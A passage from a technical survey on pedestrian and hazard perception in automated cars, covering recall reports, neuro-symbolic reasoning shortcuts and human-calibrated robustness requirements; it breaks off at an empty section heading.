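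Speed is one obstacle to using these descriptions for braking. *Vision and Language* (2026) notes that a language model can be too slow or expensive to run as often as a real-time planner. Such a model could still alert the planner to a hazard far ahead while faster software handles nearby objects.

Another approach is to train the model to give a warning instead of a description. *Observe Before You Alert* (2026) tested such a system, VLALERT, on 2,211 simulated collisions seen from fixed roadside cameras. It gave at least one alert in 88.9% of the clips, an average of 7.3 seconds before impact. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a general model without special training for the task, rarely gave any alert. But every clip ended in a collision, so a program that always gave an alert would have scored 100%. An alert seven seconds before impact may have been a response to the developing collision or only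 to a busy junction, and the results don't show which.

*ReactBench-AD* (2026) tested how six newer models that produce driving actions directly respond to objects that appear in the car's path. Four are vision-language-action models, which turn images and text into driving actions, and the other two combine actions with predictions of how the scene will change. The models reacted weakly, and often barely at all, despite strong results on standard driving benchmarks. Broad training on images and text therefore did not reliably make them brake.

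The same study found that brief further training on edited scenes made one of the models, ReCogDrive, react much better, with little loss in ordinary driving. The improvement extended to real scenes and to objects absent from the extra training. This suggests that developers need examples of the right response, but not of every possible object.

### Faults described in recall reports

Benchmarks show what can go wrong in a test, while recall reports give evidence from cars on public roads, usually with little technical detail. American manufacturers write the descriptions themselves and submit them in Part 573 reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. Driverless-car companies have often left the field for the cause of the defect empty.

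The clearest example of a scoring fault involved a wooden utility pole. In May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit the pole at low speed while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that together could cause such a collision:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
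- The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was no other object near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Waymo does not define "damage score" in the report, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision would do. If so, the software may have recognised a pole and still underestimated the harm from hitting it. *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a post on a safety engineering blog, discusses how a low score for utility poles could have passed peer review, simulation and road testing. It suggests that the fault may have gone unnoticed because it involved a pullover combined with a pole in an area the map treated as safe. Waymo changed both the software and the map.

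The Cruise crash of October 2023 involved a different kind of classification error. A human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but also struck her. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) states that the software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. The car therefore tried to pull over and dragged her forward, when it should have stayed where it was. The report does not state that the software failed to recognise the pedestrian.

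Two other recalls involved wrong predictions about vehicles that the software had detected. In March 2023, a Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible connection. The bus had pulled out in front of the car, and its rear section hid the front one. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software assumed that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, even though the bus was slowing down. This prediction relied on how articulated buses normally move and conflicted with the motion of the visible rear section.

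Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle and extended into the next lane. A Waymo car mispredicted the truck's motion and hit it. Several minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same truck. The two failures were not independent, because copies of the same software can make the same mistake in the same situation.

American drivers must normally wait while a stopped school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the company's cars sometimes stopped or slowed for a bus, then drove on because the software classed them as being in the bus's way. A change in how the software predicted other vehicles' intentions triggered this behaviour. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions, and it does not attribute the problem to a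 failure to recognise school buses.

A later incident did involve a wrong answer about what the car had seen, but a person gave it. On 12 January 2026, after the software update, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked a remote human assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The NTSB reports that the assistant answered "No" and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. No crash occurred. The question was the right one for applying the traffic rule, but the answer was wrong, so having a person check a label does not guarantee that the rule's premise is true.

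In other recalls, it is not clear whether recognition failed. Waymo's cars had 16 reported collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, seven in the regulator's initial request and nine that Waymo reported later. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes them to how the software detected the object or how it responded. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), cars that drove at speed into motorway construction zones in 2026 had given other hazards too much priority, failed to recognise the zone, or both. By contrast, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that detected a flooded lane that might be impassable and slowed down but did not stop.

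### Braking for any occupied space

Salay and Czarnecki's requirement to detect all obstacles suggests a rule that the car should brake whenever lidar or radar shows something in its path, regardless of how the object is labelled. Unlike the 8-foot fallback, this rule applies even when a detector gives a wrong result with high confidence. Researchers have also trained networks to find objects in images without classifying them. *VOLA* (2026), which uses a vision-language model to predict objects' attributes, cites *Lost and Found*, a 2016 dataset of small road hazards, and later work of this kind.

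Such a rule would probably have helped with the utility pole, because a low damage score could not have cancelled the need to brake. It would help with chains and gates only if the sensors detected them, which is harder for a thin chain than for a wall. It would not make a car wait for a school bus in another lane, because that requirement comes from a traffic law about school buses. It would also miss a flooded road, where the hazard is the surface itself.

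In Tempe, a rule based only on the space an object currently occupied would have triggered braking too late. Uber's software already treated unknown objects as obstacles if they were directly in the car's path. The woman was first partly in the path 1.5 seconds before impact, when about 28 metres remained. Stopping from 44 mph at 7 m/s² also takes about 28 metres, even if full braking starts instantly. The rule would also have needed to use her motion, which the car could have measured without classifying her.

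The main problem with braking for everything is false alarms. A lidar can register steam or spray as an object, and a plastic bag may fill the same space as a rock. Suppose a system checks the road ahead ten times a second and wrongly reports an obstacle in one check out of 10,000. At 36,000 checks an hour, it would brake without reason three or four times an hour. Requiring five reports in a row would remove many of these errors but would delay braking by about half a second, in which a car at 45 mph travels 10 metres. Uber's one-second delay was the same compromise with a longer wait.

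Regulators opened an investigation of Cruise after three reports that its cars had braked hard and been hit from behind. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) gives several possible reasons for such braking, including mistaken predictions about a vehicle close behind and wrong responses to a supposed risk ahead. Cruise told regulators that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers, so the recall is not evidence that the problem was common. Still, the collisions show why developers can't simply set the system to brake whenever it is in doubt.

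Class labels can reduce false alarms. In the COOOL results, marking every object as a hazard scored 0.355, while removing ordinary traffic classes raised the score to 0.535. This is only indirect evidence about braking, since neither method checked whether an object was in the car's path. A rule that checked this without using class labels would ignore many of the parked and passing cars that lowered the first score.

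Labels also help predict motion that has not started yet. Without them, a cautious planner might assume that anything beside the road could move at 3 m/s in any direction. Under that assumption, an object could reach any point within 7.5 metres in 2.5 seconds. The planner would have to allow for every lamp post and litter bin beside an ordinary street ending up in front of the car, and the car would hardly be able to move. A detailed map can identify permanent objects such as lamp posts, but the planner still needs to distinguish a litter bin from a child standing next to it.

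Uber's revised software combined the two sources of information by using an object's label to suggest possible goals and keeping all of the object's earlier positions even when the label changed. A wrong label can still suggest the wrong goal, but it no longer erases the evidence of where the object is going. The Cruise bus collision shows that developers must also decide what the planner does when an object's observed motion contradicts the prediction. If the visible part of a bus is slowing down, the planner should brake for it even if the software expects the bus to keep moving.

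## When a system obeys the rule but learns the wrong concept

The cars in the last section's crashes and recalls did something wrong, and investigators could trace the collision back to the software. A car can also do the right thing while relying on a wrong concept. If its software mistakes pedestrians for red lights, the car stops for both, and no road test will reveal the mistake as long as stopping is always the right response. This error is a particular risk when developers train a perception network through the safety rule itself.

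### Training a network through a rule

In neuro-symbolic training, a network called a concept extractor takes an image and outputs a probability for each named concept, such as "pedestrian" or "red light". The developers write a rule that turns these concepts into a decision. They compare the decision with the correct one and adjust the network, but not the rule, to reduce the error. Often they have no labels for the concepts, because labelling every concept in every image can be expensive (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, 2026), so they rely on the rule to give each concept its meaning. This is the symbol grounding problem with a rule in place of Harnad's dictionary.

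Under a simple driving rule, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may go otherwise. Suppose an image shows a red light and an empty road, and the extractor gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2. If the two are independent, the probability that neither is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the system assigns "stop" a probability of 0.92. Stopping is correct, so the training error is small.

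Now suppose the image shows a pedestrian and no traffic light, and the extractor outputs the same two numbers. It has the two concepts almost exactly reversed, but the probability of "stop" is still 0.92 and the training error is just as small, so nothing in the training favors the correct concepts.

DeepProbLog, a widely studied neuro-symbolic system, calculates the probability of each decision by adding up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that lead to it. Semantic Loss instead penalises a network during training when its outputs conflict with the rule, and Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) showed that all three can still learn the same wrong concepts, a problem it calls a reasoning shortcut.

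### Twenty-seven ways to make the right decision

A pedestrian and a red light can each be present or absent, which gives four possible situations. When neither is present, the right decision is "go", and the extractor can produce it only by reporting that neither is present. In each of the other three situations, the right decision is "stop", and the extractor can produce it by reporting any of those three. There are therefore 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to label the situations without changing a decision. One is the intended labeling, and the other 26 are shortcuts.

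These shortcuts do no harm while the rule stays the same. Marconato and colleagues say they are not a problem for an application that needs only accurate decisions that comply with the rule. But one attraction of separate concepts is that engineers can reuse them under another rule. Suppose they move the extractor to an ambulance that may pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is present. The table covers an extractor that reports a red light whenever there is a red light, a pedestrian or both.

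| True situation | What the extractor reports | Ordinary rule | Emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go |
| Red light only | Red light only | Stop | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop | Go (wrong) |
| Both | Red light only | Stop | Go (wrong) |

The system makes the right decision every time under the ordinary rule, even on a test set that covers all four situations. But in an emergency, the same extractor causes the ambulance to drive towards the pedestrian.

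Fifteen of the 27 mappings would let the ambulance drive on in at least one situation with a pedestrian. Another eight would never do that, but would stop the ambulance at a red light on an empty road. The remaining four, including the intended one, give the right decision under both rules.

A shortcut also means that the rule no longer correctly explains the system's decisions. When the car stops for a pedestrian, it records a red light as the reason, so an engineer reading the log would look for a fault in the wrong place. Further training can spread the error. Marconato and colleagues describe how such a system, when later taught the concept "stop sign", may learn to treat stop signs and red lights as the same thing.

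### The definition and the four causes

The formal definition compares two mappings. Let g stand for the true situation, α for the mapping from true situations to the ones the extractor reports, and β for the rule that turns a situation into a decision. In the simplest case, where the extractor always reports the same thing for the same situation, α is a reasoning shortcut if:

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data, but α(g) ≠ g for at least one possible g

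In words, the rule gives the right decision for every training example even though the extractor misreports at least one situation. Marconato and colleagues proved that the number of mappings that fit the training data equals the number of learnable α that meet the first condition. Their proof assumes that the image determines which concepts are present and that the concepts determine a single decision. A pedestrian completely hidden behind a van violates the first assumption, so the count includes errors of meaning but not errors caused by missing information.

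The formula contains the four causes of shortcuts that they identify: the rule, the data, the learning objective and the network's architecture. As the table shows, changing any one of them in the pedestrian example changes the count.

| Change | Mappings that fit, including the intended one |
|---|---|
| None: ordinary rule, all four situations in the data | 27 |
| Rule: train on the emergency rule as well | 4 |
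| Data: no pedestrian ever appears without a red light | 36 |
| Objective: different situations must get different reports | 6 |
| Architecture: a separate extractor for each concept | 1 |
| Separate extractors, but no pedestrian without a red light | 2 |

The architecture has the largest effect. If the pedestrian extractor receives only the road and the light extractor receives only the traffic light, neither can use the other's evidence. An empty road with a green light forces both to output "absent". A pedestrian at a green light then forces the pedestrian extractor to output "present", because nothing else can produce the decision to stop. A red light on an empty road forces the light extractor to output "present" for the same reason.

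This argument depends on which situations the training data include. If pedestrians in the images cross only when the car has a red light, the light alone explains every stop, and an extractor that never reports a pedestrian fits the data perfectly. Recordings from cities where pedestrians obey the signals could easily have this gap, and the car would then miss someone crossing against the lights.

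A network can also blend several mappings, for instance by giving "pedestrian" and "red light" equal probability whenever either is present. If two mappings fit, so do infinitely many blends of them, though a given system may not be able to express them all. According to Marconato and colleagues, if only the intended mapping fits, DeepProbLog and similar systems that predict the decisions perfectly must have learned the right concepts. This result assumes unlimited data, and real training rarely reaches a perfect fit.

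### Concept accuracy beside decision accuracy

The counts show only that shortcuts are possible. Marconato and colleagues tested whether networks learn them, using pairs of handwritten digits. Each system had to learn to predict the sum of two digits from training data that included every possible pair but didn't label the individual digits. For each of three systems, they trained models until they had 30 with nearly perfect predictions. Shortcuts affected 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models, 82.9% of those trained with Semantic Loss and all of the Logic Tensor Networks. When they changed the models to read each digit separately, none had a shortcut.

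They then restricted the training data to 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each with two even digits or two odd digits. The models still read the digits separately, but they could now swap the meanings of even and odd digits and get every sum right. The researchers measured quality with the F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms into one figure out of 100. The three systems scored between 85 and 99 on the sums and below 1 on the digits.

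The result was less extreme on real driving images. The BDD-OIA dataset contains dashcam images with labels for four actions (move forward, stop, turn left and turn right) and for 21 concepts, such as a green light or an obstacle. The table shows results for DeepProbLog, which guarantees that its decisions obey the rules.

| Training | F1 for decisions | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Decision labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
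| Decision labels, with a penalty for neglecting some concept values | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Decision and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Decision and concept labels, with the penalty | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concept labels only, with the rules added afterwards | 64.8 | 60.3 |

Shortcuts explain only part of the gap between 39.4 and 100. Even a network trained directly on the concept labels scored only about 60, because the concepts are hard to recognise and some labels are poor. The difference of about 21 points between the first and third rows is a better estimate of what the network lost by learning concepts from decisions alone. Its mistakes are more direct evidence of shortcuts, because for some actions it reported the same combination of concepts whatever the true combination was.

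DeepProbLog scored about three points higher on decisions without concept labels than with them, so a developer choosing by decision scores would have picked the system with much worse concepts. The comparison also included a network that used concept labels but replaced the written rules with a learned formula. It scored 70.8 for decisions and 62.1 for concepts, so the written rules did little for accuracy on these images. They did ensure that the system never issued commands to stop and move forward at the same time, even when its concepts were wrong.

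BDD-OIA has no ambulances, so it can't show what happens when the rule changes. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduces rsbench, which includes a version of BDD-OIA made from computer-generated traffic scenes. Researchers can choose which combinations of objects appear in training, then test the same concepts under the emergency rule. The table gives F1 scores from 0 to 1.

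| System | Decisions | Concepts | Decisions under the emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Network using CLIP features | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts and combines them using learned weights instead of a written rule. This one received concept labels for about 700 examples. CLIP is a model trained on images and text. Bortolotti and colleagues had to estimate the last two networks' concepts after training, using a technique that adds noise.

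All five systems did worse under the emergency rule, as the theory of shortcuts predicts, but those with better concepts did not show a smaller drop. The CLIP network had the lowest concept score and the smallest drop, while the concept bottleneck model had the highest score and lost 0.15. An average over all the concepts may be too coarse, since the emergency rule depends mainly on telling pedestrians from red lights. An engineer who plans to reuse a concept would therefore learn more from the confusions between particular pairs of concepts than from the average.

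### Satisfying a rule by never asserting its premise

A rule of the form "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. A network can therefore satisfy "if there is a pedestrian in the path, brake" by never reporting a pedestrian. A program that searched the network's logs for violations would find none.

Training can push a network towards this result. Suppose a system gives P the probability p and Q the probability q, and treats them as independent. The probability of violating the rule "if P, then Q" is then p(1 − q). Training can reduce it by lowering p, with a strength proportional to 1 − q, or by raising q, with a strength proportional to p. If p is 0.3 and q is 0.1, the push to lower p is 0.9 and the push to raise q is 0.3. As p falls, the push to raise q weakens.

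Takemura and Inoue (2026) call this a constraint satisfaction shortcut in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*. They tested it with handwritten digits, removing the label from every 6 in the training data and instead supplying the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A network could learn to recognise a 6 from this rule, or it could satisfy the rule by never calling an upside-down image a 9. The table shows how each method treated images of a 6.

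| Method | Upside-down image not called 9 | Upright image called 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Loss | 100% | 0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 99.6% | 7.8% |
| NeurASP | 98.8% | 0% |
| DeepProbLog | 93.7% | 0% |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 77.7% | 92.3% |
| DeepStochLog | 35.0% | 97.7% |

A high figure in the first column is a bad sign, because an upside-down 6 looks like a 9. The first four methods satisfied the rule by not classifying upside-down sixes as nines, and at least three of them never recognised a 6. Overall accuracy hid this failure because only about a tenth of the digits were sixes. NeurASP still classified 87.6% of all digits correctly.

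Takemura and Inoue's method represents the logic program as a matrix and ties each network output to one definite statement. They argue that this makes it harder to satisfy a rule by treating many classes as partly true. But the method's advantage depends on the data. On a second collection of handwritten digits, it recognised only 42.4% of the sixes. When the researchers hid the nines instead, it recognised 65.6% of them on the first collection and 19.4% on the second. They tested it only on digits and say its value for real-world images has yet to be established.

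### What the remedies cost

Labelling the concepts is the most dependable way to keep a network from learning the wrong ones. If the data includes every possible situation with correct labels, only the intended mapping fits. But labels cost money and can be wrong. In the BDD-OIA driving dataset, annotators had marked many of the concepts needed for a left turn as absent when they were present, and concept labels did not remove the shortcut there. Even a network that no longer confuses pedestrians with red lights may miss a pedestrian in a reflective jacket.

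Training on several tasks can replace some of the labels, because each task rules out mappings that the others allow. When Marconato and colleagues trained systems to add a restricted set of digit pairs, the concept scores were close to zero. Systems that learned to add and multiply the same digits scored between 98.3 and 99.8. A driving system would need tasks whose answers depend on the difference between a pedestrian and a red light. Four mappings still fit after the emergency rule is added, because neither rule depends on whether the light is red when a pedestrian is present. Recordings of ambulances passing red lights are also much harder to collect than arithmetic examples.

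A single well-chosen example can sometimes rule out wrong concepts as well as a whole task can. In another of Takemura and Inoue's tests, the training data contained only four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two fix the meanings of 0 and 1. The other two allow the images of 2, 3 and 4 to be read as 2, 3 and 4, as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only the first reading, and it raised NeurASP's accuracy on the digits from 41.1% to 97.4%.

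Adding the same sum raised the accuracy of Takemura and Inoue's method only to 68.3% and left DeepProbLog at 0.2%. Even when every shortcut has been removed in theory, training may not find the remaining mapping. DeepProbLog's figure also needs caution, because other researchers obtained about 43% with it on what appears to be the original four-sum task. How each team set up the system may matter as much as which method they used.

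Developers can count the shortcuts before training a model. The rsbench suite includes a program for this, which considers a narrower class of mappings than the formula above. For a rule that checks whether an odd number of three digits are ones, the program counted 24 possible mappings when the data covered every case and 192 when the data contained a single example. It works for every task in the suite except BDD-OIA, the one with real driving images, which does not meet the program's assumptions.

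Separate extractors need no labels and reduced the count to one in the pedestrian example, and they are easy to build for two digits printed side by side. In a street scene, someone first has to separate the traffic light's pixels from the road's, and a program that could do this reliably would already have learned much of what the extractors are meant to learn. Bortolotti and colleagues list driving among the tasks whose images make it hard to extract the concepts separately.

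A less demanding aim is to have the system indicate which of its concepts are unreliable. In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) train several extractors in turn. They reward each one for making the right decisions and for assigning different concepts from the earlier ones. One extractor might label both pedestrians and red lights "red light", and another might label both "pedestrian". Averaging their outputs gives each of these concepts a probability of about one half. A green light, which every extractor has to recognise correctly, keeps a high probability.

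The researchers measured calibration error, the average gap between a system's confidence and its accuracy. On BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog had a concept F1 score of 34 and a calibration error of 84%, so it was wrong about many concepts while nearly certain of its answers. BEARS cut the calibration error to 58% across all concepts, and from 75% to 14% for the concepts used to decide between moving forward and stopping. Training time grows in proportion to the number of extractors, and the experiments used between five and ten.

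Better calibration helps engineers detect a bad concept but does not repair it. If the ambulance's extractor gives "pedestrian" a probability of one half at every red light, the planner can either ignore the uncertainty and risk hitting someone, or stop at every red light and give up the exception that the rule was meant to allow. The uncertainty estimates are more useful during development, when engineers can use them to choose which objects to label. In a test with coloured shapes, labelling the 50 objects for which BEARS's predictions were least certain raised concept accuracy above 90%, while choosing objects at random left it at around 75%.

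### When rules correct perception

Rules can also improve recognition. DeepStochLog learned to recognise 97.7% of the sixes using only the rule about upside-down nines, with no labelled sixes, so a rule can sometimes supply a concept that the labels leave out. More often, researchers use rules to correct a network that already has labelled concepts. Adilova, Schulz and colleagues (2021) did this in *Plants Don't Walk on the Street*, an initial study of networks that classify every pixel of a street scene. They combined hand-written and learned rules about how objects in traffic relate to one another, and reported that the rules made the network more robust to several severe image distortions.

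Suppose a detector gives a green shape a 60% chance of being a plant and a 40% chance of being a pedestrian, perhaps because a man is carrying a Christmas tree. The tracker reports that the shape is crossing the road at walking pace. If half of all pedestrians near the road move like this, and the tracker wrongly reports such movement for one plant in a thousand, the weights are 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006 for a plant. The tracker's report therefore corrects the detector's guess, raising the probability of a pedestrian from 40% to 99.7%.

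The rule helps here because it adds evidence that the classifier did not use. The detector had already learned "plant" and "pedestrian" from labelled images, and the tracker measured movement separately. In training that produces shortcuts, the rule and the decision are the only evidence for what the words mean, so the learned meanings cannot be checked against anything independent.

Scene graphs apply the same idea to several objects at once. A scene graph represents each detected object as a point and each relation, such as "on" or "behind", as a link between two points. If a torso is directly above a bicycle, a rule over the graph can raise the probability of the label "cyclist", even if a parked car hides the legs. But if the software gets a relation wrong, the rule can turn a correct label into an incorrect one.

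A rule that is nearly always true can do the most damage in the rare case where it is false. Suppose a detector gives a stranded driver on a motorway a 60% chance of being a pedestrian, and a rule treats pedestrians there as a hundred times less likely than the detector assumes. The probability falls to about 1.5%, and the car discards a correct detection. Uber's software similarly failed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Engineers could let such rules raise but never lower the probability of a pedestrian. This would protect the stranded driver but cause more false alarms.

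## Requirements stated as changes that must not matter

Rules that link concepts do not settle what each concept should respond to. Engineers who cannot define "pedestrian" can still list changes that should make no difference. A woman remains a pedestrian when snow starts to fall or she puts on a red coat.

An invariance requirement expresses this as a formula. If F is the detector, I an image and g a change such as added snow, then for every image:

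F(g(I)) = F(I)

Other changes should alter the output in a predictable way. If g moves a pedestrian 40 pixels to the right, the box around her should move by the same amount. This property is called equivariance and is written F(g(I)) = g′(F(I)), where g′ is the matching change to the output. *TigAug* (2025), a method for testing traffic-light detectors, uses both kinds of change. Adding rain to a picture should leave the detected lights the same, while recolouring a light from red to green should change its reported state to green.

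Both formulas are partial specifications because they restrict how two outputs relate without specifying what either should be. As with an if-then rule, a detector can satisfy them by never reporting a pedestrian, so engineers need a separate accuracy requirement.

### Why small numerical changes are not enough

Research on robustness often uses a narrower requirement: the system must give the same answer for a given image and every image whose pixel values differ from it by at most a small amount, such as 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, point out that this property is natural to express mathematically, but that it is unclear how to formally require a perception system to detect everything relevant to the car's decisions. Formal verification can in principle prove robustness, although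 it is hard to apply to networks of realistic size. The property matters because researchers have fooled vision systems by changing a single pixel.

A new coat is a much larger change. If a black coat has pixel values of about 40 by day and a white one about 200, the difference is 160, or 20 times the limit. A new posture also exceeds the limit, because pixels that showed a leg now show the road. Raising the limit does not solve the problem. With a limit of 128, every image could be changed into the same uniform grey image, so a detector that met the requirement would have to give the same answer for all images.

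### Testing without labels

Metamorphic testing checks a system against invariance and equivariance requirements. A tester changes an existing image and compares the system's outputs for the original and the altered version. The altered image needs no new label, so running thousands of tests takes little extra work. Early versions for driving changed an image's brightness, rotated it or blurred it, and later ones used trained image generators to add snow or fog.

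Requiring outputs to be exactly equal is usually too strict. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) notes that this can cause many false alarms, because detected boxes drift slightly between versions of a scene. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) therefore allows the outputs to differ within a set tolerance.

Engineers must also decide how far a change may go. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise* (2025), a study of test relations generated by ChatGPT, includes one stating that a detector should still find partly occluded objects. Without a limit on occlusion, this relation would apply to a pedestrian with only one shoe showing.

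### Using people to set the limit

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) use experiments to set the limit for changes that must not matter. They hold that if a change does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect a vision system's either.

They first needed a common scale for different changes, so they used Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), an existing measure of how much of the original's visual information an altered image keeps. They define visual change as 1 − VIF, which runs from 0 for no loss of quality to 1 for a complete loss, and set it to 0 if people cannot see the change or if it improves the picture. A brightness setting would not work as the scale, because raising the brightness can reveal an object in a dark picture but hide one in a pale picture.

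About 2,000 people then took part through Amazon's crowdsourcing platform. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of visual noise, and the participant chose "car" or "not car". For each of eight changes, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Five people judged each picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same picture.

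The researchers sorted the altered pictures by how much they had visibly changed and looked for the point at which people's performance fell by a statistically significant amount. The table gives two thresholds for each type of change, one for how often people were right and one for how often their answer matched the answer for the original.

| Change | Threshold for correct answers | Threshold for unchanged answers |
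|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Red, green and blue levels | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The two thresholds can differ because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If a loss of contrast makes 20 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same although 40 answers have changed.

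Hu and colleagues use the thresholds to define two classes of requirement. Under correctness-preservation, a system must be at least as accurate on altered images as on the originals. Under prediction-preservation, it must keep its original answer at least as often as it does when the change is minimal. The second requirement needs no labels, because it only compares the system's answers on altered images with its answers on the originals.

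For frost, a system must be as accurate as before on images with a visual change of up to 0.84. For changes of up to 0.91, it must keep its answers as consistently as it does under minimal frost. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, correctly classified 99.57% of the original images and 99.07% of the frosted ones, so its errors more than doubled, from 43 to 93 per 10,000 images. It kept 99.11% of its answers, just short of the required 99.2%.

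### The noise test that ResNet50 failed

Hu and colleagues demanded 95% confidence that a system meets a requirement. To test ResNet50 with Gaussian noise, a random speckle, they drew 200 batches of 50 images and added noise within the human range. Accuracy fell by an estimated 0.0045, with a standard deviation of 0.0061. The upper end of the confidence range is the estimate plus 1.645 standard deviations:

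0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 ≈ 0.0145

A model passes only if the result is zero or less. ResNet50 therefore failed correctness-preservation. It also failed prediction-preservation, where the same calculation gives 0.0011 + 1.645 × 0.0045 ≈ 0.0085.

The estimated fall in accuracy was smaller than its standard deviation, so this failure is weak evidence that noise harmed ResNet50. With that much uncertainty, a model could pass only if it were a percentage point more accurate on noisy images than on clean ones. ResNet50 could not have passed, because it had already classified 99.53% of the clean images correctly and could improve by at most 0.47 points.

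None of the 13 models in the study met the requirements with 95% confidence. Hu and colleagues were not surprised, because the models' training had not covered the whole range of changes that people tolerate. The strictness of the test may also be part of the reason, but some of the shortfalls were large. On CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images, one model's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed.

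Each requirement compares a system's performance on altered images with its own performance on the unaltered ones, so passing does not prove that the system is good. In an illustration with a few pictures, ResNet50 is right on one of three originals and on a third of the brightened versions, which satisfies correctness-preservation. A pedestrian detector that missed half of all people in clear weather could also satisfy it if it missed half of them in frost.

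### Clothing, pose and occlusion have no dial

The participants' task, choosing between "car" and "not car", is also much easier than detecting a pedestrian, which can require finding a small figure in a street and marking where it is. Hu and colleagues left object detection to future work. Their thresholds also depend on the images. For frost, the threshold for correct answers was 0.84 on ImageNet but 0.61 on CIFAR-10, so a carmaker would have to repeat the experiment with pictures from its own cameras.

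All eight changes affect the whole image, as a camera adjustment or a change in the weather would. The researchers deliberately excluded changes that cannot produce a continuous range of images. VIF also limits the method because it applies to changes that resemble blurring, fading or added noise. It cannot measure how different a raincoat is from a suit, or kneeling from standing.

The hidden share of a person's body is a poor scale for occlusion because the same share can have very different effects, depending on which part is hidden. Covering the legs raises the miss rate far more than covering the face. The score in *Occlusion for Free* sorts pedestrians into coarse categories such as "partly" and "heavily" hidden, and does not estimate the exact share. The paper added artificial obstacles to training images only if more than half of the pedestrian stayed visible, a limit chosen without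 measurements on people. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) has adjustable levels of occlusion, but only for dirt and rain on the camera, not for objects in the scene such as a van in front of a child.

### Whether people are the right standard

Human drivers are an imperfect standard for an automated car because they also fail to notice pedestrians, especially at night. If nobody can make out a man in dark clothes in a camera image, the detector can miss him and still meet a requirement based on human performance. Lidar might still detect him, and the car should then brake. The time limit may also make the thresholds too lenient, because someone who sees a picture for 200 milliseconds performs worse than a driver who watches the road for several seconds.

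Networks also react to images differently from people. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with 7,718 participants, tested 14 image changes and asked people to choose among 16 categories. No network matched human accuracy across the whole range of any change, and the gap was widest for blur. But under Gaussian noise with a visual change above 0.85, the best three networks were more accurate than people. If testing stopped at a human threshold, it would end near the point where these networks begin to do better.

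Four types of noise affected people in much the same way, but most of the networks handled uniform noise better than Gaussian noise. Engineers therefore can't assume that a network will treat two changes alike because people do. The same three networks were at least as consistent as people at every level of Gaussian noise. No participant saw a picture twice, so the human figure includes disagreement between different people, which favours the networks in this comparison. The networks in the follow-up date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

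### Generating new people and scenes

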